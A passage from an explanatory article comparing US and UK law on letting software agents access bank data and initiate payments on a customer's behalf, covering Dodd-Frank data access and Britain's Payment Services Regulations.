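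US law gives customers only part of such a right. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires financial firms to give consumers access to their account data, and it defines "consumer" to include an agent or representative acting for one. It is debatable whether that includes software, and regulators, banks and technology companies have disputed the detailed rules since 2024. Even if software counts, the provision covers only information and doesn't require a bank to carry out an agent's payments.

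Britain already has something close to certified delegation for payments. Under the Payment Services Regulations, a bank must let authorised payment initiation firms make payments from a customer's online payment account if she consents, and it can refuse only for good reasons related to fraud or unauthorised access. The largest banks must also support repeated transfers between a customer's own accounts within limits she sets in advance. A savings agent from an authorised provider could use this to move her £8,500 without holding her password.

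The arrangement covers only payment accounts, so a bank needn't let an outside agent trade in an investment account or open a new savings account. The bank can use it to check which firm sent a payment and whether the customer consented to that kind of payment, but not whether she wanted the lamp from Northlight.
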